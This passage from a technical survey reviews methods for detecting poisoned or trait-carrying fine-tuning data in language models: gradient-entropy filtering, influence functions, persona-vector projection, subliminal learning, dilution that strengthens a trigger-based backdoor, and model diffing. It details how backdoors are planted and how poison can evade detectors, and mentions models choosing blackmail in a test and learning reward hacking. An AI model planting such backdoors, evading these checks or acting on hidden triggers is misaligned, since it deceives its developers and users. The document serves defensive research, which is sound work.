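A gradient scores 0 if it is concentrated in one direction, 0.75 if it is spread evenly over eight, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score high because each one has to teach the trigger and its response while preserving the model's normal behaviour.

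The method smooths the scores into a curve, finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7. The method doesn't require a trusted set or an estimate of the poison rate.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four datasets of questions and short answers, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the prompt and a biblical writing style. Recall was 100% for all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the backdoor never worked after filtering. Precision works out at 95% or more on three datasets and between 54% and 58% on the fourth, WebQA. Recall stayed at 100% for poison rates from 1% to 90%. At rates of 5% or less, the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 82%, which corresponds to a precision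 of about 70% when recall is 100%.

Two competing methods cluster the examples, CUBE by activations and GraCeFul by gradients. When more than half the data was poisoned, their F1 scores fell to 50% or less. On clean datasets, CUBE removed up to 43% of the examples and GraCeFul up to 48%, while GradSentry removed 0.06% from two datasets, 0.6% from a third and 10.6% from WebQA.

Those last figures are probably the best guide to the illustrative set of a million examples, where 250 poisoned examples would be too few to make a second peak. If GradSentry caught all 250 with a false-positive rate of 0.06%, it would also flag about 600 clean examples. Its precision would be 29%, which is excellent for so rare a poison. At WebQA's false-positive rate, it would flag over 106,000 clean examples, and its precision would be 0.2%. The fixed threshold of 0.7 may also be wrong for a particular model, since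 the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to about 0.80 across models.

### Whether GradSentry detects backdoors or long answers

Every attack in these tests taught the model to add the same thing to its answer, an invitation to click on a link. This matters because of how the gradient is built up. For the output layer, it is a sum over tokens,

*G* = Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *e*ₜ) *h*ₜᵀ

where *p*ₜ holds the probabilities that the model gave to every possible token at position *t*, *e*ₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and *h*ₜ is the model's final activation there. Each token adds a single direction. If only the tokens in the response count towards the loss, as is usual in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can fill at most two directions and score at most 0.25. No response shorter than seven tokens could reach a score above 0.7.

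Answers to factual questions often have fewer tokens than that, while the added invitation has more. GradSentry may therefore have been partly detecting long responses. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a filter that flags long responses, so their tests can't show whether it was. In the travel company's dataset, clean and poisoned replies are both a few sentences long, so the clean ones might score as high as the poisoned ones. A backdoor that changes a single word or number might barely affect the score.

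The choice of layer also matters. The output layer and several of the last layers worked well, but in the middle layers the automatic threshold typically flagged nearly every example.

### Influence on questions with the meaning reversed

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test example would change if a training example counted slightly more. In the notation of *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), the influence of training example *z*ᵢ on test example *z*\* is

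*I*(*z*ᵢ → *z*\*) = −*g*\*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ and *g*\* are the two examples' gradients and *C* is the curvature, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. A negative value means that giving the training example more weight would make the model better at the test example.

Inverting *C* takes the most computation, because *C* has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary and the other how its output gradients vary. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion numbers with two that have about 34 million between them.

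*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses influence functions to look for training examples whose influence does not depend on meaning. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, a clean positive training review should help with other positive reviews and hurt when someone edits those reviews to say the opposite. If the model has learned that a certain name always means "positive", the examples that taught it that association should have much the same influence before and after the edit.

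With one kind of edit, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. About 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so choosing at random would have done almost as well. In this experiment, Li also measured influence on the 100 test examples with the most trigger words, which a team that didn't know the trigger could not have identified.

Li then combined six edits. Some reverse the meaning with a negation or an opposite word, and others rephrase or reorder the text. On 1,000 film reviews, 3.3% of them poisoned, flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the edits gave 100% recall and 66% precision. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several types of edit gave 91% recall and 100% precision. These results are much better, but they rest on only about 33 poisoned examples. High variation is also an odd sign of poison, because the original idea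 was to look for influence that stays the same. Li attributes this to the trigger interacting differently with different edits.

Results on other models were weaker. In a test on maths problems with 1% poison, six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining still stopped the backdoor. All the poisoned responses in this test were the same sentence, so counting duplicates would have found them with very little computation. On the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the six-edit method needed too much memory. A simple cut-off on the influence scores had 100% recall and 5.9% precision at a 5% poison rate, so it flagged about 85% of the data.

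Influence scores can also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC did poorly on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and that repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that these scores are known to be sensitive to randomness in training.

A more basic difficulty is that influence must be measured on a particular behaviour, so a team needs an example of the bad behaviour to look for the training examples that contributed to it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses backdoor poison to test a related method for this kind of tracing. Before release, the team usually has no example of the bad behaviour. Even when it has one, the highest-ranked training examples may not be the cause, as Rosser and Lee found.

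### Projecting responses onto a character trait

A team that is worried about a particular behaviour can screen the training data for it before fine-tuning. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team can measure how far the activations for each training response point in the direction of the trait.

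*The Assistant Axis* (2026) follows the same recipe to build directions for 240 traits. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study then produces 2,400 responses of each kind, and an LLM judge scores how strongly each response shows the trait. If the instructions make enough difference to the scores, the trait vector is the average activation over the encouraged responses minus the average over the discouraged ones:

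*v* = *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋

To screen a training example, the checker runs it through the model, takes the activations *h* at the response and computes the projection *h* · *v*/‖*v*‖. A high value means the response resembles responses that show the trait. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can also reveal a change in the model's character, but only once the fine-tuning has happened.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this kind of screening on pairs of datasets that taught a model the same false fact in two ways, one of which tended to make the model misbehave more generally. Each of the eight trait directions it used in Qwen3.6-27B perfectly separated examples of its own trait on held-out data, but only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two datasets for all seven facts. The datasets' average scores on that direction differed by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores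 are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.65 for individual examples, so the method can tell two large datasets apart but is of little use for picking out individual examples.

A dataset's average score would not reveal rare poison. Suppose 250 of a million responses are poisoned and score, on average, four standard deviations above the clean average. They raise the overall average by only 0.001 standard deviations, which is about the size of its random error. Scoring each example separately would work far better. If clean scores follow a bell curve, only about 32 in a million lie more than four standard deviations above their average, so a threshold there would catch about half the poison with few false alarms. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a bell curve does, which would mean more false alarms.

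The eight directions also cover only eight traits. *Knowingly Wrong* points out that this kind of screening cannot flag a dataset whose harm nobody anticipated. The travel company could build a direction for answering in German, but only if it already suspected such a backdoor.

### Cost of screening a million examples

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need a full training run on the suspect data and another after filtering. Since the team was going to train a model anyway, the extra compute is roughly one training run plus a single pass over the data to record activations.

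GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters, or 6 to 14 hours for a million examples. Its tests used short examples, and examples as long as those in Rufus-Air would take much longer. Projecting responses onto trait vectors should take less compute per example because it doesn't require a gradient, but the team first has to generate and judge 4,800 responses for every trait.

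Influence functions are much slower. Li's six-edit method took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on a high-end GPU, with a model of fewer than 100 million parameters. At that rate, a million examples would take 4,000 hours, or over five months, but the 10,200 examples that the imaginary detector flagged would take only about 41 hours. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Li used seven GPUs and tracked a single layer.

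### Attackers who know the method

Few of these methods have faced an attacker trying to evade them. The 2018 activation-clustering study discusses such an attacker and finds no obvious way to evade the method, but does not test any attempt. Hayase and colleagues tested poison designed to weaken spectral signatures. The spectral-signature method mostly failed to remove this poison, while SPECTRE removed nearly all of it. Hayase and colleagues did not test poison designed to evade SPECTRE. Li's tests used existing attacks, and nobody had tried to disguise the datasets in *Knowingly Wrong*.

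Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack with full knowledge of GradSentry, but GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% on all four datasets. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker could target the entropy score directly, and they claim robustness only against the attack they tried.

GradSentry and persona vectors both score examples using the model before it is fine-tuned. If that model is public, an attacker can compute the same scores, just as with perplexity. The activations of a model trained on the team's full dataset are harder to predict, because the attacker rarely has the rest of the data. A team could also score examples with a private model, but it is unclear how much this would reduce recall, because Zhao and colleagues always used the model they were about to fine-tune.

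## When no single example looks wrong

The screening methods so far all look for examples that don't belong. This works only if particular examples cause the harm, and in several recent experiments they did not. Some models learned a behaviour that no training example displayed, and others kept a behaviour after researchers deleted the examples that seemed to teach it.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

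Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, a process called distillation. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that distillation can pass on traits that the text does not appear to contain, which they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher to love owls but had it write only sequences of numbers, and they discarded any output that referred to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students fine-tuned on the numbers named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

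Harmful traits spread in the same way. Teachers fine-tuned to misbehave in many situations passed this on through number sequences, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations. The team's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, describes a student that became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Neither LLM judges nor models with examples of the data in their prompts could reliably detect the hidden traits.

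Readers can notice very little in a list of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 statements about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An LLM judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the team fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 paraphrases that scored above 0.95. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and its preference for eagles by 11.1, compared with a model trained on paraphrases written without the instructions. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

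The paraphrases transmitted the trait almost as well when they contradicted it. When the student was trained on faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins, its preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The researchers also looked for words that were unusually common in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of the unrelated statements. One candidate, "wave", always made sense in context and appeared five times in 10,000 examples, compared with once in the neutral set, so a word-frequency filter would have almost nothing to detect.

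Sometimes the signal is in the scores used for training, not in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model picked up hidden traits from the scores that a judge gave to lists of numbers. None of the 2,621,440 recorded lists contained the name of an animal.

### Why the teacher and student usually share a base model

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model, as *Subliminal Learning* reports. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student's starting weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + ε*d*, where *d* is the direction in which earlier training moved the teacher and ε is small. For some input, let *J* be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about ε*Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to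 reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction of

ε*J*ᵀ*Jd*

The component of this movement along *d* is proportional to

*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

so a small step of imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and copying the same outputs need not move it along *d*.

In an extreme case, Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained a small student network on pure random noise. The student gained its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two networks had the same starting weights.

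This calculation doesn't explain the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain such cases with steering vectors, which are directions that push a model towards some behaviour when added to its activations. They measured how the instructions changed the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning changed the student's. The two changes pointed in much the same direction.

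The researchers then tested whether this direction was the cause. When they removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they dropped the instructions and added the direction instead, the student learned the trait. Undoing fine-tuning's change along the student's own direction removed more than half of the behaviour, so the direction explains most of the effect but not all of it.

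A steering vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to write. A filter removes the mentions of cats and leaves the numbers. Learning the vector helps a student model trained on those numbers predict them, and it also gives the student the love of cats. Another model's cat vector would change its numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, an open model, with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers that another open model, Qwen, had written under the same traits.

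Some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up more of a preference when its vector could steer Qwen more strongly, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, had no steering effect, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals. Transfer also depends on the training method. In three open models, preferences transferred only when the team trained a small adapter with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent push along the vector.

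The origin of the data is therefore worth checking. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for bad traits. If the travel company buys synthetic conversations, it should ask which model wrote them, and be especially careful if it is about to fine-tune that same model. Using a different model to write the data doesn't guarantee safety, though. Draganov and colleagues tested poisoned data that works regardless of which model wrote it or learns from it, and it got past every dataset defence they tried.

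### Old bird names and a Victorian model

A model can also learn something unexpected from the ordinary meaning of its training examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona that extended beyond its vocabulary for birds.

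A likely explanation is that someone who habitually uses these names probably lives in the 19th century, and the model learned to answer as such a person would. Each example is a harmless answer to a simple question. A reviewer might notice the old names, but would have to guess how training on hundreds of them would change a model. The effect was much weaker in open models, so a test on a small open model might not show what the same data would do to a larger one.

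### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, while Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can create one. Their main experiment involves a backdoor like the travel company's, except that no training example contains any German.

The teacher model was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that began with the name Michael. The same model without the instructions wrote clean lists for prompts with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned student models on the poisoned lists alone or on a mix of poisoned and clean lists, and asked them ten conversational questions, with and without the name.

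A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required still had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the discredited belief that dilution strengthens a remedy. They explain it with a regression model that has two coefficients. One, *u*, links German to the task of continuing a list of numbers, and the other, *v*, links German to the name. With *n*ₚ poisoned lists and *n*꜀ clean lists of exactly the same kind, the model amounts to choosing *u* and *v* to minimise

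*n*ₚ(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *n*꜀*u*² + *au*² + *cv*²

The term with *n*ₚ is small if the task and the name together account for the trait in the poisoned lists. The term with *n*꜀ is small if the task alone doesn't predict the trait, as in the clean lists. The terms with *a* and *c* penalise departures from the original model. The name is a small part of each example, so it needs a large coefficient to have much effect, which is why *c* is much larger than *a*.

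Without clean lists, the cheapest solution attributes nearly everything to the task. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the student answers them in English. Clean lists show that the task can occur without the trait, which makes a large *u* costly, so the name has to account for the trait instead. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*꜀))

For less well-matched clean data, the formula multiplies *n*꜀ by a similarity *q* between 0 and 1. The table compares the formula with the experiments on Qwen3-8B, using Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

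| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4.0% | 3% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% | 81% |

The formula predicts the overall pattern but not the details. For sets of 30,000 lists, it predicts the strongest effect when about half are poisoned, but in the experiment the effect peaked at 30%. It also cannot explain why another open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. In one run, that model answered in German 74.0% of the time.

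Two further tests fit the explanation better. When the team removed the names from every prompt, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The backdoor also disappeared when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers. Replacing only half the lists weakened it.

The effect isn't limited to hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues added the name Michael to 600 requests answered with old bird names. After training on these, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 requests with modern bird names and other users' names raised this to 71.9%. The team measured these rates with an LLM judge that it found lenient. In a small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits with a white patch, adding clean digits to the training data raised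 the share of errors the patch caused on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

### Testing a batch by itself

A team might sensibly test a new batch of data by fine-tuning a trial model on that batch alone. If the travel company did this with 5,000 examples like the poisoned lists, the trial model would pass every test, even one that used the trigger. The company might then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing the batch with 100,000 similar examples of its own.

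This could happen without an attacker. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for marking a task instead of doing the task well. Each example included an instruction that openly asked for reward hacking, a technique meant to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions when the same instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When these examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% with that instruction and 4.5% with a normal one.

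So a trial should use the mixture that the team plans to train on. This takes more work, because the team has to repeat the trial whenever the mixture changes, and it still won't reveal a backdoor unless a test prompt contains the trigger. More generally, an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset, which a filter ignores if it checks examples one at a time.

A team is more likely to detect the poisoning in the prompts than in the answers. Nothing in the number lists looks German, but the name Michael appears in 5,000 prompts, and comparing word counts with older data might reveal this. Clarke and colleagues suggest that teams remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as a template, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but their experiment without names shows that it can work when the team knows which feature to remove.

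Filtering could also help by reducing the number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor, so a filter would have to remove roughly 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists to prevent it.

Clean data doesn't always strengthen a hidden trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that diluting a poisoned dataset with clean answers weakened its effect at every adapter size. The results may differ because this trait was a general preference, measured without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and nearly always trained an adapter, so nobody yet knows how common the effect they found is in large-scale fine-tuning.

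### Deleting behaviours that nobody planted

Removing suspicious examples helps only if the behaviour disappears with them. Rosser and Lee tested whether it does, using a partly trained version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Besides the habit of validating upset users' feelings, they tested six other behaviours that no attacker had planted, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically liberal and refusing harmful requests.

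They ranked the examples in four ways: with an LLM judge, with EK-FAC influence scores, by how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each example, and with a probe (a simple classifier trained to recognise a behaviour from activations). They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random, except for refusal, where the probe and the judge were best at finding the examples behind it.

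Two further experiments suggest that the other habits did not depend on particular examples. The researchers deleted every bold marker from the training text, but the retrained model used bold just as often. They also trained a model on coding problems alone, and most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. The increase in refusal disappeared, but it returned when they added back the quarter of the original examples that seemed most responsible for it.

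This fits Rosser and Lee's view that most of the habits came from earlier training, in which case almost any chat data could bring them out. They did not rule out that the model learns the habits from a weak signal spread across all the examples.

The same methods worked much better on the half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat. Training on this mixture made the model misbehave on questions unrelated to finance, a known effect called emergent misalignment. Each method removed half of the examples, and the researchers then retrained the model and measured its misaligned answers.

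| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

A detector's recall doesn't fully predict how well filtering will work. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left about twice as much misalignment, apparently because some bad examples matter more than others.

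Unlike the OLMo habits, the risky advice came from one source, and the model didn't misbehave when trained without it. A planted backdoor should usually resemble this case, because a model wouldn't associate Odile Marchetti with German without training on the poisoned examples. Filtering stopped the backdoors in Chen and colleagues' translation tests. A vague trait such as a political preference is harder to remove, because other training data may also encourage it.

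Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives another example of successful filtering. While learning from pairs of better and worse answers, an earlier OLMo model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples a probe flagged and retraining the model significantly reduced this compliance. The result is encouraging, but it also concerns refusal, the one behaviour Rosser and Lee could reliably filter.

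### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's June 2026 report *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found a similar problem in Gemini, a commercial model family. Google DeepMind had already found that Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) behaved much like the released versions on safety tests, so it matters whether filtering the SFT data can change their behaviour.

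The report considers seven possible reasons why filtering fails:

- Mild versions of the trait get past the filter and grow into stronger ones.
- The teacher passes on the trait through subliminal learning.
- Fine-tuning tells the model that it is Gemini, and the model copies what it learned about Gemini in pretraining.
- The remaining examples still suggest an assistant that would have the trait.
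- The prompts don't show how to behave in the relevant situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts cause the trait even with good answers.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

To narrow these down, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying only which model had written the answers. They measured three traits: expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and choosing blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared with the original answers, which came from other models. The answers were therefore the main cause of both traits. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on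 which model had answered them.

The team then looked for the responsible examples. For the doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

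One possible reason is that a replacement answer shows the model what to do instead, while after a deletion the model's behaviour depends on the remaining examples. An answer from another model can show Gemini 3 Flash how to accept a date in 2026. If the date prompts are missing, it may learn from Gemini's other answers to doubt the date. The researchers don't know whether this happens because the model adopts a whole persona or because it generalises from milder examples. They think ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

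If the company replaces suspicious answers with another model's rewrites, the rewrites may pass on that model's traits. The company also has to choose the right prompts. The blackmail experiment worked because someone guessed that role-play mattered, but few people looking for the source of blackmail would start with role-play.

### Comparing whole datasets

If the signal is spread across thousands of examples, a checker can look for it in their average. This is simplest when the checker already suspects a trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) scored responses by comparing a model prompted to have the trait with neutrally prompted models, and adjusted the scores for length. Data from biased teachers scored higher on average than neutral data, whether the bias was towards malicious responses or a love of owls. The difference for owls was smaller and depended more on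 the wording of the prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared hidden-trait data with clean number lists by averaging activations over 512 examples of each, and examined average gradients in a similar way. The gradients were clearly related to the steering vector behind each dataset. But the researchers say they probably could not have identified or interpreted the signals without already knowing those vectors. A checker could therefore find that two datasets differ without learning how the difference would affect a model trained on them.

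Comparing several datasets from the same teacher may reveal a hidden trait they share, even if the checker doesn't know the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, which computes the change that each dataset would make to a base model. It estimates the direction of the shared trait from the average of these changes and how they vary between datasets. The checker can then push a model further in that direction until the trait is strong enough to recognise. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher.

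*GhostBusters*, published by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda in November 2026, introduces GradDiff, which also looks for a trait without needing it specified in advance. They tested it on datasets built by Draganov and colleagues, with hidden traits concerning Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Persona vectors would have required a separate direction for each suspected trait.

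Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, describes 4,000 poisoned responses, each with a clean counterpart. GradDiff labelled the differences as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These labels don't name the four subjects, but they would give a reviewer a good idea of what to test. A competing method, ActDiff, produced labels less obviously connected to the subjects.

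The travel company would have no clean version of each conversation to compare it with. It could have a trusted model answer the same prompts, but many of the differences between the two sets of answers would come from writing style. A real change in tone or policy could look just as suspicious as a hidden trait.

As with persona vectors, rare poison barely moves an average. Suppose that a trait shifts each poisoned example by δ standard deviations in some direction. In a dataset of *n* examples with poison rate *p*, the average moves by *p*δ, while its random error is about 1/√*n*. For the shift to be at least three times the random error,

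δ ≥ 3 / (*p*√*n*)

If all 4,000 examples are poisoned, a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations is large enough to detect. The shift has to be about 0.2 standard deviations for the 5,000 poisoned lists among 105,000, and 12 for 250 poisoned examples in a million. Even 12 is optimistic, because the checker has to search many directions for one that stands out. Comparing averages therefore works much better when the teacher that generated the dataset has a hidden trait than when an outsider has slipped in a few hundred examples. A team can improve its chances by comparing each source separately, so that clean data from other sources doesn't hide the difference.

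Barlark also reports that, once the team knows what the trait is, replacing poisoned responses with their clean counterparts generally removed it better than deleting them, as with Gemini. Replacing responses at random helped too, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data. In one test, the researchers replaced only 1% of the poisoned responses and retrained the model. Before any replacement, the model mentioned the hidden subject 63% of the time. That rate fell to 31% when a new method called SwapMagic chose the responses, 37% with an existing method called MAGIC, 54% with an LLM judge and 61% with random choices.

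A mention rate of 31% is still far too high for a team that wants to remove the trait. The methods were also slow and expensive, and the researchers say that applying them to the largest models may be difficult. They call their test "an unrealistically favourable proxy task".

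## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Poisoned data that passes every check still has to change the model, and a team can look for that change directly by comparing the fine-tuned model with a trusted reference model. The comparison can begin while training is still running.

### Signals during the training run

At each step, training software normally plots the average loss on the current batch of examples and the gradient norm, which is the size of the weight change computed from that batch. Poisoned examples affect both numbers, but usually too little for anyone to notice.

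Suppose a team trains on the illustrative million examples in batches of 64. One pass takes 15,625 steps, and at most 250 of them include a poisoned example. If a poisoned response starts with a loss 2 higher than a typical one, it raises its batch's average by 2/64, or about 0.03. If the losses of clean examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, batch averages vary by about 0.5/√64, or 0.06, by chance. The poison therefore raises the loss curve by about half its usual random variation, at no more than about one step in 60.

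The gradient norm may be slightly more sensitive. If the examples' gradients point in unrelated directions and the poisoned one is five times as large as each of the others, the norm of the batch gradient rises by about 17%. A garbled clean example could cause the same rise.

Averaging the loss over a batch hides most of the useful information. When Wu and colleagues measured each example's loss individually, the losses separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction to what they expected. Training already calculates these losses, so a team could log them for every example on every pass with almost no extra computing. The team would still have to work out whether high or low losses were suspicious.

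The team can also run a fixed list of prompts on copies of the model saved during training. A backdoor hardly changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts, but it may change the probabilities the model gives to different words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained a code word. Without the code word, the model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers. Yet fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text more consistently than that of any other word. They compared only the finished model with the original, but a team could make the same comparison at any point in training.

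### Why ordinary tests miss a conditional behaviour

Suppose a share *q* of a team's test prompts contain the trigger, and the backdoor works on a share *s* of those. The chance that *n* test prompts all produce normal answers is then

(1 − *qs*)ⁿ

When the trigger is a rare code word, *q* is effectively zero, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not help. The tester has a better chance when the trigger is a common topic. Another of Petrowitsch's models brought up whales in 79% of its answers about classical music. If one test prompt in 1,000 is about classical music, the team needs about 3,800 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these answers, and someone then has to recognize it as a sign of tampering.

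Average test scores are even less likely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger appears in 0.1% of test questions, the backdoor can change a model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is much smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% right on a test of 1,000 questions.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with clean models trained the same way without the poison. The backdoors barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. However, some of the models scored unusually on tests of truthfulness or became easier to talk out of their refusals in general, so a strange result on an unrelated test can be a useful warning.

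Even prompts that test for the right kind of harm can miss it if they lack the trigger. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, put a standard set of 330 harmful requests to models that attackers could misuse. Many looked fairly safe until the researchers phrased the requests in the form the attack had taught the model to recognise.

### Reading the difference in activations

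Model diffing is the study of what training changed inside a model. The simplest method is to run the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same neutral text and subtract one set of activations from the other. If fine-tuning has given the model a general leaning towards some subject, that leaning may show up in the difference even when the text is about something else.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 passages of web text and the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference over all the passages *x*:

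δ*ⱼ* = average of [ *h*ⱼ(fine-tuned, *x*) − *h*ⱼ(reference, *x*) ]

This takes very little computing. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so each model has to process just 50,000 tokens, about as many as in ten examples from Rufus-Air.

The result is a list of numbers that can't be read directly, so the team interpreted it in two ways. They converted it into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and they used it as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated prompts. One model, from the research on subliminal learning, had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences. Its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

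The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on invented documents to instill false facts, six to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a game, and one to express a love of cats. An LLM agent saw the words and the steered answers, could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models, and then described the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another LLM graded the description from 1 to 5.

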